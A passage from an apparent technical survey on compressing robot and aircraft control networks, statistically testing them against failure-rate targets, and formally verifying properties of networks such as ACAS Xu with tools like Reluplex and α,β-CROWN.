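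Even so, the largest network at 8 bits succeeded about as often as the medium one at 32 bits (75 against 74 per cent) and took 11 milliseconds per decision instead of 133, because quantizing let it fit in the computer's memory. Similarly, in the driving study, the full-sized network survived conversion to 8 bits but the pruned one did not. A large network at low precision may therefore be a safer choice than a small one at the same precision, although two studies of small policies are not enough to establish a general rule.

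### Tests on larger robot models

Most recent work on compressed policies concerns vision-language-action models, which have up to several billion parameters and turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Researchers usually test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects.

In *VLAQuantBench*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran 94,574 simulated episodes with four such models. Storing the weights in 8 bits hardly affected success. Quantizing the activations to 8 bits as well did little harm to three of the models, but OpenVLA-OFT's success rates on the four groups of tasks fell from 92.5–100 per cent to 2.5–64 per cent. With 4-bit weights and activations, three of the four models failed every episode.

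An engineer also cannot predict the damage from quantization by testing each layer alone and adding up the losses. In one model, quantizing two groups of layers separately lowered the success rate by 1.0 and 5.5 percentage points, but quantizing both together lowered it by 97.5. In another test on the same model, quantizing 41 further layers raised the success rate from 7.0 to 70.5 per cent. For OpenVLA-OFT with 8-bit activations, leaving a single output layer of 28,672 parameters at its original precision restored nearly all of the lost performance.

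*LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) reports milder effects. Over more than 180,000 episodes, most 4-bit versions performed as well as the 16-bit originals on the standard tasks. The two studies are compatible because Bukhari and colleagues mostly quantized the part of the model that processes images and language, and in their tests of OpenVLA-OFT they did not quantize the sensitive output layer.

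Tests on standard tasks can also miss a loss in performance. Bukhari and colleagues repeated their tests with changes to the camera angle, lighting, starting position and other conditions, using the same altered tasks for the original and compressed models. Some compressed versions that had shown no significant loss on the standard tasks lost 1.5 to 4.3 percentage points on the altered ones. In *SPAR* (2026), a pruned and retrained model nearly matched the original on the standard tasks but succeeded in 78.20 per cent of the altered ones, against 84.45 per cent for the original.

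As in the driving study, similarity of actions was a poor guide to success. Bukhari and colleagues found that the error in recorded actions varied about twentyfold among general-purpose quantization methods, with no difference in success. Under altered conditions, the success rate fell by 2.3 percentage points for a method with 3.3 per cent error but did not fall for one with 3.6 per cent error.

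The few results from physical robots are mostly encouraging, but the samples are small. In *ActQuant* (2026), a model compressed to about 3 bits per weight succeeded in 75.0 per cent of trials on a real arm, compared with 77.5 per cent at 16 bits. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *FoldQuantVLA*, found that keeping some sensitive layers at 8 bits, rather than using 4 bits throughout, raised success from 80.0 to 92.5 per cent. Each version had 80 trials, so the difference was ten successes.

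At 2 bits, whether a policy still works can depend on the compression method. In simulated tests of one model, *Quantizing in the Loop* (2026) reports a success rate of zero with AWQ, a widely used general method, and 63.8 per cent with its own. The uncompressed model scored 60.4 per cent. A claim such as "this policy tolerates 4 bits" is therefore incomplete unless it names the method, the layers compressed and the test conditions.

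Success rates also don't show how serious a failure is. Dropping a cup on the table and striking a person both count as one failed episode. An assessor needs a safety score more than a success rate. *Don't Run with Scissors* (2025), which examines pruned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, scores safety separately by recording events such as collisions and movements beyond the joints' limits.

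Smaller models do not always run faster either. Bukhari and colleagues found that quantization cut memory use by a factor of two to three, but when they timed two models on a data-centre processor, no quantized version was faster than its 16-bit original. In one of these models, the component that used most of the processor's time had stayed at 16 bits.

In one of their test runs with AWQ, a single camera image produced an activation too large for a 16-bit number, and the program controlling the robot crashed. Averages would not have revealed this fault, and the error in recorded actions had not indicated it. Other AWQ versions of the same model had completed their 2,000 episodes normally, but they also failed when the researchers replayed that image.

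## Testing a policy against a failure-rate target

A compressed policy that completes 2,000 episodes without failing may still fail in the next one. An engineer can calculate how strongly a failure-free record supports a target failure rate, and how many trials a given target requires. Testing can support modest targets within weeks, but not the very low failure rates people expect of aircraft.

### From a tolerated rate to a number of trials

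Suppose a policy may fail in at most a share $p$ of trials, where a trial is one encounter, one task or one hour of operation. If the true failure probability is exactly $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The engineer makes $n$ large enough to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

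The approximation works for small $p$ because $\ln(0.05)$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. Engineers say that $n$ clean trials support the target with 95 per cent confidence. This means that a policy with a failure rate above $p$ would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time, not that a policy that has passed is 95 per cent likely to meet the target.

For $p=10^{-4}$, the rule requires about 30,000 trials without a failure. If each is a one-minute encounter, one test rig can finish them in three weeks. For $10^{-9}$ per hour, a rate that aviation engineers associate with catastrophic failures, the rule requires about 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years on one rig, or 34 years on 10,000 rigs running day and night.

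The same rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a run of trials with no failures. In the driving study by Irfan and colleagues, the best possible result on a task was eight successes in eight trials. Setting $(1-p)^8=0.05$ gives $p=0.31$, so even that result is consistent with a failure rate as high as 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

A test with some failures can still support a target, but it has to be longer. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, give the limit for $k$ failures in $n$ trials:

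$$\bar q=\max\left\{q:\ \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}q^i(1-q)^{n-i}\ge\delta\right\}$$

Here $\bar q$ is the highest failure probability that the result leaves plausible, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the true probability is higher than $\bar q$. With $\delta=0.05$ and a target of $10^{-4}$, one failure raises the required number of trials from 30,000 to about 47,400, and two raise it to about 63,000. The engineer has to fix the number of trials in advance, because extending the test after each failure until the result meets the target makes it easier for an unsafe policy to pass.

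A test that allows no failures also rejects many acceptable policies. Only 22 per cent of policies with a true failure rate of half the limit would complete all 30,000 trials without a failure. Even at a tenth of the limit, about one policy in four would fail the test. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs either a policy with a failure rate far below the limit or a longer test that allows a few failures.

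### Why testing cannot reach very low rates

Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument for conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined two apparent ways to reduce the testing required. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the failures that engineers find and fix during development, but they still need far too much testing to support such low rates. Fault-tolerant designs run several separately written programs and compare their answers. If two programs failed independently, each once in 10,000 hours, they would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But this assumes independence, and confirming it at that level would take as much testing as the design was supposed to save.

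Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what an assessor should believe about the future after $t_0$ hours without a failure. If the failure rate is constant, and the assessor began by treating all rates as equally plausible, the probability of a further $t$ hours without failure is

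$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is therefore only one half. An assessor with strong earlier evidence, for instance from a similar product, can justifiably be more confident, but someone has to defend relying on that evidence.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the arithmetic to cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving non-stop at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20 per cent would require data on about 96 deaths, so the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

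Testing the rate of less serious events takes less driving. For injuries, which occur at 77 per 100 million miles, the failure-free distance is only 3.9 million miles, or about two months of driving for the same fleet. However, a good injury record does not establish a low death rate unless there is reason to think the two rates rise and fall together. The calculation also assumes the software stays the same for 12.5 years, which no developer would accept.

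### Simulation, scenarios and importance sampling

Developers answer that they do not have to wait for events to occur on real roads or in real airspace. Each of their methods needs fewer trials because it adds an assumption.

In simulation, ten thousand processors, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, could complete 3 billion hours of trials in under two weeks. Relying on these trials adds the assumption that failures occur about as often in the simulator as in reality. Vincent and colleagues let the true failure probability exceed the simulated one by up to $\alpha$, which raises their limit from $\bar q$ to $\bar q+\alpha$. More runs reduce $\bar q$ but not $\alpha$. To support a target of $10^{-9}$, an engineer would have to know that the simulator understates the failure probability by less than $10^{-9}$, and checking this by real operation alone would again take billions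 of hours.

Scenario-based testing divides operation into kinds of situation, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing. If kind $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of operation and the policy fails in it with probability $p_i$, the overall failure probability is

$$p=\sum_i w_i\,p_i+w_0\,p_0$$

The last term covers situations missing from the list. Engineers can run most trials in the difficult kinds of situation and few on empty roads. They must assume that they know each kind's share, that the tested examples represent their kind, and that the list is nearly complete. If unlisted situations make up one hour in a million and nobody has evidence about them, engineers cannot claim a failure rate below $10^{-6}$ per hour, however well the policy performs in the listed situations.

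Importance sampling deliberately draws dangerous situations more often than they occur, then corrects for having done so. Let $f(x)$ be the real probability density of situation $x$, and $g(x)$ the density that the engineer draws from. The estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\,F(x_i)$$

where $F(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose one encounter in a million is of a difficult kind, and the policy fails in a tenth of those. The failure probability is $10^{-7}$, so ordinary sampling would need 10 million encounters on average to find one failure. If the engineer makes every second encounter a difficult one, 1,000 runs will produce about 50 failures. Each counts as only $2\times10^{-6}$ of a failure, and the estimate again comes to $10^{-7}$.

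The reduction in runs depends on the figure of one in a million. If difficult encounters are ten times as common as that, the estimate is ten times too low. The method can also miss failures in situations the engineer thought harmless and so seldom sampled. Julian and colleagues used weights of this kind for ACAS Xu, and simulations of such networks missed collisions that verification researchers later found. When a few encounters carry most of the weight, 1.5 million runs may give an estimate no more precise than a much smaller ordinary sample would.

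### Mean cost and the cost of the worst runs

A test can also record how bad each run was, as a cost, rather than only whether it failed. The engineer then has to choose which feature of the costs to limit. For a cost $J$ and a level $\tau$ such as 0.95, Vincent and colleagues define two alternatives to the mean:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\tau(J)=\inf\{y:\Pr[J\le y]\ge\tau\},\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(J)=\frac{1}{1-\tau}\int_\tau^1\mathrm{VaR}_\gamma(J)\,d\gamma$$

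Value at risk (VaR) at level 0.95 is the smallest cost such that at least 95 per cent of runs cost that much or less. At the same level, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which Santara and colleagues used in training, is the average cost of the worst 5 per cent of runs. *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2022) labels both measures by the size of the tail, so its level 0.05 corresponds to 0.95 here.

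They also use entropic value at risk, which is never lower than CVaR. It is the highest mean cost that could arise if the real distribution differed from the assumed one by up to a set amount, so it allows for some error in the model. The table compares a policy whose cost is always 1 with one whose cost is 100 in 1 per cent of runs and 0 in the rest.

| Measure | Always costs 1 | Costs 100 in 1% of runs |
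|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| VaR, level 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1 | 20 |
| Entropic VaR, same level | 1 | about 77 |

Within the worst 5 per cent of runs, one in five has a cost of 100, so the CVaR is 20. The dangerous policy scores better on VaR because all its bad runs lie beyond the 95 per cent mark. A safety requirement expressed as VaR therefore needs a level high enough to include the accidents it is meant to limit.

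### Bounds from simulated runs

Nobody knows these quantities exactly for a realistic robot, so they have to be bounded from a finite number of runs. Akella and colleagues prove that the largest of $N$ observed costs is at least as high as the VaR with confidence $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the tail. This is the failure-free rule, with a failure defined as a cost above the largest one observed. For a 5 per cent tail and 95 per cent confidence, 59 runs are enough.

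Vincent and colleagues extend the result so that more test runs give a tighter limit. With 100 runs, the engineer can set the limit at the second-largest cost instead of the largest.

The mean and CVaR are harder to bound because a single enormous cost can dominate either of them and may not appear in the sample. The engineer must therefore supply a maximum possible cost, $J_{\max}$. The bound adds a margin for the part of the tail that the runs may have missed, whose size is

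$$m=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose every observed cost is zero and the maximum is 100. After 100 runs, $m$ is 0.122 and the upper limit on the mean is 12.2. The limit on the average of the worst 5 per cent is $mJ_{\max}/0.05$, which stays above the maximum until there are about 600 runs and takes about 15,000 to reach 20. When every run has zero cost, this general formula requires more runs than necessary. The engineer can instead treat any cost above zero as a failure and use the simpler rule, which gives the same limit of 20 after 299 runs.

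Vincent and colleagues checked their bounds on simulated walking and swimming robots. They computed each bound from 100 runs, repeated this 1,000 times, and compared the results with estimates from 10,000 runs. The bounds held at least as often as promised, although the confidence level was only 80 per cent. The bounds on VaR and failure probability were fairly tight, while those on the mean and CVaR were looser.

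The controllers in these experiments were fixed sequences of commands, but the proofs also apply to neural networks because they treat a whole run as one random draw, regardless of how the policy works. The proofs require that runs be independent and that the simulator either match reality or have a stated limit on its mismatch.

### Testing several versions and keeping the best

Compression usually produces several candidates, and choosing the one with the best test result weakens the evidence for it. Suppose ten compressed versions all have failure rates just above the limit, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent.

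To keep the overall error probability at $\delta$ when testing $m$ versions, each with its own independent runs, Vincent and colleagues allow each test an error probability of $1-(1-\delta)^{1/m}$. With ten versions and a target failure rate of $10^{-4}$, each version needs about 53,000 trials without a failure instead of 30,000. They demonstrated the correction on a simulated robot hand that had to turn an egg of uncertain weight and friction. When they picked the best of 20 plans, each tested in 30 runs, the corrected bound held at the stated confidence level, but the uncorrected one did not.

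The same problem arises when a team tests a network, repairs a failure and tests again. The repaired network is a new candidate. If the team trained it on the failed cases, those cases are no longer independent evidence.

### Pick-to-Learn: a certificate from the training data

Holding back data for a test leaves less for training, which is a problem when the data come from experiments on a physical machine. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use the same data for both.

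The engineer starts with $N$ recorded situations, an initial policy and a requirement, such as staying within a cost limit. The procedure finds the situation where the current policy breaks the requirement most severely, adds it to an initially empty training list, and builds a new policy from that list. It repeats these steps until the policy meets the requirement in every situation outside the list.

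If the list is short, the policy meets the requirement in many situations that it did not need for training. Those situations then work almost like a test set, with a correction because the procedure looked at them when deciding which to add. For a final list of $k$ situations, the bound on the failure probability is the value of $r$ that solves

$$\delta\sum_{j=1}^{N-k}\frac{\binom{N-j}{k}}{(1-r)^{j}}=N\binom{N}{k}$$

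With 2,000 situations and 95 per cent confidence, a policy built from ten of them has a failure-rate bound of about 1.1 per cent. If the starting policy passes everywhere and the list stays empty, the bound is about $4.5/N$, compared with $3/N$ for an ordinary failure-free test. The correction is modest, but the bound is still far above the failure rates required for aircraft.

In one experiment, Paccagnan and colleagues predicted where a simulated oscillator would end up after a fixed time. They built a region from 2,000 end states and bounded the probability that the oscillator would end up outside it. The bound, at 99 per cent confidence, averaged 3.4 per cent over 20,000 repetitions. The region was more than 10 per cent smaller than the regions produced by methods that held out some of the data.

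The recorded situations must be independent draws from the same distribution as future ones. The theorem does not restrict the training method, so an engineer could include pruning and quantization in it. Each pass would then produce a compressed policy, and the certificate would apply to that policy. The certificate does not cover a policy compressed after the procedure has finished. Repeated training can be slow, although each pass can start from the previous network.

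### PAC-Bayes certificates for reinforcement learning

PAC-Bayes theory bounds the average error of a whole distribution of networks instead of a single one. The engineer chooses a distribution $P$ before seeing the data and a distribution $Q$ afterwards. For errors between 0 and 1, one common form of the bound, which holds with confidence $1-\delta$, is

$$L(Q)\le\hat L(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}$$

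Here $L$ is the true average error, $\hat L$ is the error on $N$ independent data points, and KL measures how much $Q$ differs from $P$. Fitting the data closely lowers $\hat L$ but usually increases the KL term. Even if $Q$ equals $P$, the margin with 100 data points is about 0.18 at 97.5 per cent confidence.

In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to policies for five simulated walking and running robots. They froze each trained policy and ran it for 100 episodes. They then trained separate networks on the results to predict the policy's return, the discounted sum of its rewards. They divided the data into up to six portions so that the distribution learned from earlier portions could serve as $P$ for the next.

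The certificate limits the error of those predictions. It does not limit the probability that the robot falls or hits someone, and a policy with a very predictable return could still have a rare and serious failure. For fully trained policies on the Humanoid task, the six-portion bounds ranged from 0.163 to 0.288, compared with measured errors of 0.067 to 0.107 (squared prediction errors, scaled by the largest return). The bounds could be much looser for policies early in training. On the Hopper task, one bound was 2.85 when the measured error was 0.155.

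Tasdighi and colleagues report that dividing the data into more portions generally gives tighter bounds, but their tables show exceptions. For all five fully trained policies on the Half-Cheetah task, splitting the data once gave a tighter bound than dividing it into six portions.

The stated confidence of 96.5 per cent holds only if the data are independent. States from the same episode are correlated, and the researchers reduced the correlation by keeping only every third or fifth state. Thinning does not make the remaining states independent, so the true confidence may be lower. Vincent and colleagues avoid the problem by counting each run once, which leaves them with far fewer data points.

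### When the guarantee lapses

All these results concern a fixed policy and a fixed distribution of situations. If the distribution changes but no situation becomes more than $c$ times as common as it was in testing, the failure probability can grow by at most a factor of $c$. A delivery robot tested to a failure rate of $10^{-4}$ on quiet streets could reach $10^{-2}$ in a district where crossing pedestrians are 100 times as common. If the new district contains situations that never occurred in testing, $c$ is infinite and the old trials give no upper limit on the failure rate.

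Changing the network has a similar effect. The trials measured how often the policy failed with one particular set of weights, and pruning or quantization changes those weights. For example, the driving policy passed all its tasks before it was converted to 8 bits, but froze at the stop line afterward.

Comparing the compressed policy with the original takes as many trials as testing the compressed policy directly. The comparison can bound the compressed policy's failure probability, which is at most the original's plus the probability that the two behave differently at some point in a run. To show that they differ in fewer than one run in 10,000, an engineer needs about 30,000 paired runs without a difference. Showing directly that the compressed policy fails in fewer than one run in 10,000 takes the same number of runs without a failure, and a direct test does not reject the policy for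 harmless differences.

Trials of the original policy can reveal faults early, but they cannot count towards the compressed policy's failure-free total. The engineer should therefore compress and freeze the network before starting the long test, and restart the count after any later change that can alter its outputs.

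## Proving a property of the network on its own

Unlike testing, verification can cover every input between two test cases. The simplest proofs concern open-loop properties, which don't require a model of the aircraft or robot. For networks as small as those of ACAS Xu, the best tools can now prove or disprove such a property in under two minutes, but an engineer still has to choose a property worth proving.

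### How to write an open-loop property

An open-loop property consists of a range of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every input in that range. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten such properties for the array of 45 ACAS Xu networks. (Guy Katz, who led this work, is not the Sydney Katz who led the 2021 work on probabilistic guarantees.)

Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder $\rho$ in feet, the direction to it $\theta$, its relative heading $\psi$, and the two speeds $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$ in feet per second. Angles are in radians and increase counter-clockwise, so a positive $\theta$ means the intruder is on the left. In these networks the lowest score marks the chosen advisory, whereas in the original table the highest did.

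| Property | In words | Input range | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\phi_3$ | If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, do not advise "clear of conflict" | $1500\le\rho\le1800$, $-0.06\le\theta\le0.06$, $\psi\ge3.10$, $v_{\text{own}}\ge980$, $v_{\text{int}}\ge960$ | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score |
| $\phi_5$ | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn | $250\le\rho\le400$, $0.2\le\theta\le0.4$, $-\pi\le\psi\le-\pi+0.005$, $100\le v_{\text{own}}\le400$, $0\le v_{\text{int}}\le400$ | "Strong right" has the lowest score |
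| $\phi_8$ | If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", repeat it or advise "clear of conflict" | $0\le\rho\le60760$, $-\pi\le\theta\le-0.75\pi$, $-0.1\le\psi\le0.1$, $600\le v_{\text{own}}\le1200$, $600\le v_{\text{int}}\le1200$ | One of these two has the lowest score |

A verifier searches for a violation. For $\phi_3$, it looks for an input in the stated range that also satisfies

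$$y_{\text{COC}}\le y_a\quad\text{for each of the other four advisories } a$$

where $y_{\text{COC}}$ is the score of "clear of conflict". If no such input exists, the property holds. If the verifier finds one, it returns the input as a counterexample, and an engineer can confirm the violation by running the network once. Property $\phi_5$ fails if any one of the other four advisories scores as low as "strong right", so the verifier has four searches to make.

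### Why a proof can take so long

Each hidden unit in these networks computes a weighted sum $z$ of the previous layer's values and applies the ReLU function, $\max(0,z)$. The unit is on and outputs $z$ if the sum is positive, and is off and outputs zero if it is negative. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) points out that everything else in the network is linear.

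When each ReLU unit is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a linear programming solver can quickly determine whether any input that produces that pattern violates the property. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, so there are up to $2^{300}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$, on-off patterns. Many of these can never occur, but the verifier still has to rule them out.

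Katz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but that no known method finds one, or rules one out, without exponential effort in the worst case. Their proof turns a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to find true and false values that satisfy all of them at once. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can evaluate a clause with terms $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

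$$1-\max(0,\,1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

For each clause of a 3-SAT formula, the network computes 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. Extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The network adds up the clause values, and the total equals the number of clauses only if the formula can be satisfied. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also be fast on every 3-SAT problem. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that any particular policy network is hard to verify.

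### Reluplex: split only when necessary

Reluplex extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It gives each ReLU unit two variables, one for its input sum and one for its output, and initially doesn't require them to satisfy the ReLU function. *DeepSafe* (2017), which used Reluplex as its verifier, describes this as solving the linear constraints eagerly and the ReLU constraints lazily.

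A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show the method:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

Suppose an engineer asks whether some $x$ between 0 and 1 gives a $y$ between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero. It raises $y$ to 0.5, which forces the first unit's output up to 0.5 as well. That unit now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which breaks the ReLU rule, so Reluplex raises its input to 0.5. This makes $x$ equal to 0.5 and the second unit's input −0.5, which is consistent with its output of 0. All the constraints now hold, and Reluplex has found an answer without trying any on/off patterns. (Katz and colleagues describe this network's output as always identical to its input, but that is true only when $x$ is not negative.)

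If Reluplex has to repair the same unit five times, it splits the problem into one case with the unit on and another with it off. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each variable can take, which often determines whether other units are on or off. After splitting on about 10 per cent of the units, it had frequently settled all the rest.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
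|---|---|---|---|
| $\phi_1$: distant, much slower intruder; "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| $\phi_2$: same situation; "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| $\phi_3$: intruder ahead and approaching | 42 | All proved | 7.8 hours |
| $\phi_4$: slower intruder ahead, moving away; not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 hours |
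| $\phi_5$: intruder near, from the left | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| $\phi_6$: intruder far enough away; "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| $\phi_7$: large vertical separation; no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | n/a |
| $\phi_8$: large vertical separation after "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| $\phi_9$: intruder nearby after "weak right"; "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
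| $\phi_{10}$: intruder far away; "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Five general-purpose solvers were tested on eight much simpler questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with four hours for each. The best of them solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so its proofs are not fully protected against roundoff error.

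The counterexample to $\phi_8$ was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Signs of this fault had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

The size of the input range greatly affects how long a proof takes. Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, which means the advisory stays the same when each input moves by at most $\delta$ from a chosen point. For one of their points, the proof took 6 seconds with $\delta=0.01$ and about four hours with $\delta=0.1$.

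### Bound propagation

Most current verifiers begin by calculating, one layer at a time, a range that must contain each unit's output. This takes less computation than searching for exact values. If the final range contains no forbidden output, the property holds for every input. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated range may be wider than the true one.

The small network above shows where the excess comes from. Suppose $x$ can lie anywhere in $[-1,1]$ and the engineer wants to prove that $y$ is at most 1.5. The first unit receives $x$ and outputs a value in $[0,1]$. The second receives $-x$, which also lies in $[-1,1]$, so its output is in $[0,1]$ too. Adding the ranges gives $y\in[0,2]$, which is too wide to prove the property, even though $y$ never exceeds 1. The upper bound of 2 would be reached only if both units output 1 at once, which would require $x$ to be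 both 1 and −1.

Linear bounds keep track of such connections by expressing each unit's limits in terms of the input. If a unit's sum $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}$$

The right-hand side is the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU curve. In the example, it gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\le(x+1)/2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\le(1-x)/2$. When the verifier adds these inequalities, $x$ cancels and the upper bound on $y$ is exactly 1, which proves the property.

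In a deep network, the lines usually differ somewhat from the true curves, and the gap tends to grow from layer to layer. Tools such as α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, reduce the gap by automatically adjusting the slopes of the lines, and run these calculations for many cases at once on a graphics processor.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can divide the problem and calculate them again for each part. With plain intervals, the example needs one split, on the sign of $x$:

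- If $x$ lies in $[0,1]$, the first unit is on and outputs a value in $[0,1]$. The second is off and outputs 0, so $y\in[0,1]$.
- If $x$ lies in $[-1,0]$, the first unit is off and the second outputs a value in $[0,1]$, so again $y\in[0,1]$.

Both ranges lie below 1.5 and together the cases cover every permitted input, so the property holds.

In a larger problem, the verifier repeats this procedure. It discards each part that the bounds prove safe, tests some inputs from the others for counterexamples, and splits whatever remains. A part in which every unit is fixed on or off is a linear problem that a solver can settle exactly. The procedure therefore always ends in principle, but it may take an exponential number of splits.

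Verifiers can split either the input range or the state of a ReLU unit. PyRAT, a tool from the French research centre CEA-List, splits inputs for small problems and ReLU units for larger networks.

Results from the 2026 verification competition show how much splitting adds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a deliberately basic entry, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds but never splits. On the ACAS Xu properties, it proved 54 of the 139 cases that hold and found 38 of the 47 violations. Three tools that split (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) settled all 186 cases.

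### Rounding the inputs and checking every case

When a network has only a few input variables, an engineer can prove a property of it without analysing its internals. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, round each input to the nearest point on a fixed grid before it reaches the network. The network can then receive only finitely many inputs, and a computer can run it on all of them.

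Jia and Rinard's ACAS Xu grid has 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and four values for each of the two speeds, which makes 860,672 combinations. Running a network with five layers of 50 units on all of them took 0.38 seconds on one processor core, and a network with seven layers of 100 took 0.87 seconds. The same results can be used to check any number of properties. Checking $\phi_9$ alone took 0.002 seconds for either network, while ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's internal calculations, took 0.6 seconds for the smaller and 171 for the larger. Jia and Rinard had to train these networks themselves because the developers of the originals could not release the training data.

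The proof applies only to the network with its rounding step, so that step has to be part of the deployed system. Rounding adds about 2 per cent to the running time. Jia and Rinard consider the loss of precision acceptable because the original lookup table also used the nearest grid point and performed well in simulation. But rounding removes the smooth change between grid points that probably helped the original network outperform the table.

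The engineer also has to check every grid point that a permitted input can round to. Grid directions are about 0.157 radians apart, so a direction of −0.4, which is within the range $\phi_9$ allows, rounds to −0.471, just outside that range. Jia and Rinard checked the 60 grid points inside the range, so they appear to have missed some that an aircraft could reach. Including them would have taken almost no extra time.

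Each added input multiplies the number of combinations. Twenty values for each of a quadrotor's twelve state variables give about $4\times10^{15}$ combinations, which would take 58 years to check at the speed of the smaller network above. The method is infeasible for camera images, since even a 32-by-32 image with only black and white pixels has $2^{1024}$ possible versions, more than the number of on/off patterns in an ACAS Xu network.

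### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The competition tests every tool on the same networks and properties, with the same time limits and on cloud computers of equal cost. In the main track, α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases, or about 94 per cent. The table shows the best result on some of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Cases settled |
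|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | about 350 s | 62 of 62 |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000–68 million | 5 | about 1,030 s | 20 of 21 |
| Small image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |

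Reluplex could not settle property $\phi_7$ of ACAS Xu in 2017, and a 2020 verifier that Jia and Rinard cite still took 1.7 hours. Three tools now settle it in under two minutes, although on faster hardware.

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Verification tools settled nearly all the cases for networks with up to 68 million parameters when only five inputs could vary, each within a small range. They could not settle a fifth of the cases for much smaller networks with 3,072 inputs.

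The organisers of several benchmarks chose hard cases on purpose, so these percentages do not estimate how often a verifier would fail in practice. The CIFAR-100 set, for example, leaves out images that a basic bound calculation can verify. A less selective test used six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. With 1,000 seconds for each case, α,β-CROWN left 5 per cent of 60,000 cases undecided overall, and 14 per cent for the worst network.

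Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. Vibecheck, which came second, had no such failures, although an AI coding assistant wrote it over two months. An assessor can check a counterexample by running the network, but has no similarly easy way to check a claim that none exists. Verifiers that output a proof for a separate program to check would solve this problem, and the organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

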